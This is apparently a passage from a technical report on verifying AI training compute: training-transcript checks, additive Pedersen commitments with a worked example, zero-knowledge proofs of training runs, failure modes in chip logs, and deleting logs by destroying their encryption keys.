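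A matching snapshot doesn't by itself establish how the model was trained, so Shavit also requires training transcripts, though he left open how to check them reliably. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) found that a model fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so an auditor can test whether each saved copy of the weights followed the data listed before it. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. They tested the checks on fairly small language models and don't claim that the checks would defeat every forgery. The checks also need the training data and the intermediate weights, so an owner that has deleted either can't use the checks to support its account.

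### Checking a total without seeing its parts

An ordinary hash tree reveals the neighboring sums when someone checks a total. An owner who wants to disclose a monthly total but no hourly ones can use commitments that add up. The best known is the Pedersen commitment, which hides a number x with a random number r:

commitment = g^x × h^r, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p

Everyone knows g, h and p. Multiplying two commitments adds the exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. In a toy example with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, an owner commits to totals of 2 and 4 for two hours, using 3 and 1 as the random numbers:

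Hour one: 2^2 × 3^3 = 108, which leaves 16

Hour two: 2^4 × 3^1 = 48, which leaves 2

Product: 16 × 2 = 32, which leaves 9

The owner then reveals only the sums, a total of 6 and a combined random number of 4. The investigator calculates 2^6 × 3^4 = 5,184, which also leaves a remainder of 9, so the total is correct. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find the hidden values by trial and error.

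A cloud provider could use this to show that its customers' totals add up to the cluster's total without revealing any customer's share. That would make compute accounting less intrusive, but an investigator would still have to find out what the compute was used for.

An owner could cancel out work done in one hour by committing to a negative number for another, so each commitment needs a range proof, which shows that the hidden number lies between zero and the most the chip could do in an hour. The chip's meter should also make the commitments itself, because the totals would still add up if the owner invented the numbers.

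If the owner destroys the random numbers used to make a Pedersen commitment, the commitment hides its contents permanently, even from much better computers. However, a large quantum computer could let someone substitute another number, which matters for records kept for twelve years. The keeper should therefore also store a signed monthly total in plain form, using a signature designed to resist quantum computers.

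### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement could be that a run followed a declared procedure and stayed below a FLOP limit. Baker and colleagues judged existing methods impractical because they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design that they estimate would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

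Proving selected calculations takes less work than repeating the whole run inside the proof system. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, starting weights and data. During training, the chips commit to intermediate results at every step, and a separate device records hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor picks a step and asks for a proof. The developer reruns that step on ordinary chips, and the proof system checks random entries in the results against the commitments. Checking 4,605 entries would almost certainly detect an error that affected at least 1% of all entries in the results.

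Each step's proof also includes a running FLOP count and checks it against a limit the developer set at the start. The proofs combine into a file of about 200 kilobytes, small enough to keep indefinitely with the coarse tier. Unlike a metered total, this file would provide evidence that the compute went into a particular declared procedure.

The developer must produce the proofs before deleting the data they depend on. For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer keep the weights from the latest 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes. At six seconds a step, that covers only ten minutes of training. To answer later challenges, the developer would have to keep everything or save enough checkpoints and settings to repeat the run exactly.

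Nobody has built the full system. Most of the estimated overhead comes from making chips produce identical results every time, and that estimate is based on tests on eight H100s with a model of 7 billion weights. The authors expect a working proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, which together make up much of current AI development. A proof about a declared run can't rule out a secret run on other chips, so investigators would still need the chips' own totals.

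### Failures and how they show

Several ordinary faults can make a total wrong or leave data behind after deletion. The keeper can find most of them while the detailed readings still exist.

| Failure | How it shows | What the keeper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bins | Fewer than 3,600 readings in an hour, or a total below the counter's rise | Mark the gap, and fill in only the total from the counter |
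| Clock drift | Shared pauses that appear earlier or later on one chip, by a growing amount | Record the clock's error, without rewriting old times |
| Counter reset | A fall in the counter or a new reset number | Start a new segment and add it to the earlier ones |
| Replaced chip | A new serial number in the same slot | Close the old chip's record with a final total |
| Double counting | A total above the counter's rise, or above what the chip could do in an hour | Accept one reading for each combination of serial number, reset number and bin |
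| Forgotten backup | Often nothing, until someone restores it | Search for old copies, and try to restore and open them |

Missing bins are easiest to spot in the middle of a log, where they leave a gap. If someone removes the last few hours, the log just appears to end earlier. The thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* calls detecting this kind of deletion one of the major difficulties in designing secure logs. A chip should therefore sign a record every hour, even when idle, so that a lack of recent records looks suspicious.

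Clock drift mainly affects timestamps. A clock that runs fast by ten parts in a million gains about 0.9 seconds a day, or 78 seconds between quarterly inspections. This hardly changes an hourly total, but it can misalign the recorded times of training steps across chips that worked together.

Replaced chips also need a physical check, because an owner could report the serial number of a chip it has sold. Shavit proposes that inspectors compare the serial number burned into a chip with that of the chip they asked to see, which also confirms that the owner still has it.

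### Deleting data by destroying its key

Overwriting a file doesn't reliably remove it. Flash drives often write new data to a different place and leave the old data behind, and copies may remain in backups. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current guidance from the American standards institute NIST, sets the realistic goal of making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort.

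One method in the guidance is cryptographic erase, in which the keeper encrypts the data from the start and later destroys the key. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including a forgotten backup. According to NIST (2025), the revised guidance allows more types of key, explains how to erase them, and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. This last change matters for chip logs because a cloud provider's drives may hold the readings while the owner or several parties hold the key.

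Each chip-day should have its own encryption key, so the keeper can preserve one sampled chip-day, or the chips under a hold, and delete everything else from that date. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 120 days of the reference cluster take only 384 megabytes. The keeper must not be able to regenerate deleted keys from a surviving master key, or the old readings would remain recoverable. If any two of three key shares can open a record, at least two holders must destroy theirs to make it unreadable.

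The deletion record should list the chips and dates, the root of the deleted data, its totals, the rule that allowed the deletion, the result of the check for holds, the method, the time and the person responsible. At 200 bytes per chip-day, these records take about 7 gigabytes a year. The keeper should retain them as long as the totals and add them to the same hash tree, so that nobody can backdate a deletion.

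Even a perfect record of this kind can't prove that no copy remains. Copying data leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector can't tell from the original whether copies exist, and can't search disks they don't know about. Destroying the key also doesn't erase readings that someone decrypted and exported to a laptop. A tamper-resistant security module can sign a statement that it has erased its key, but this shows only what happened inside that module. The statement is much stronger evidence if the module created the key and never released it.

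Whoever keeps the logs can lower the risk that someone keeps a copy by letting people analyze the readings only on a controlled machine that records every export. Beyond that, the owner has to rely on penalties for anyone who does keep one. If a copy turns up, the root in the deletion record will confirm that it is genuine.
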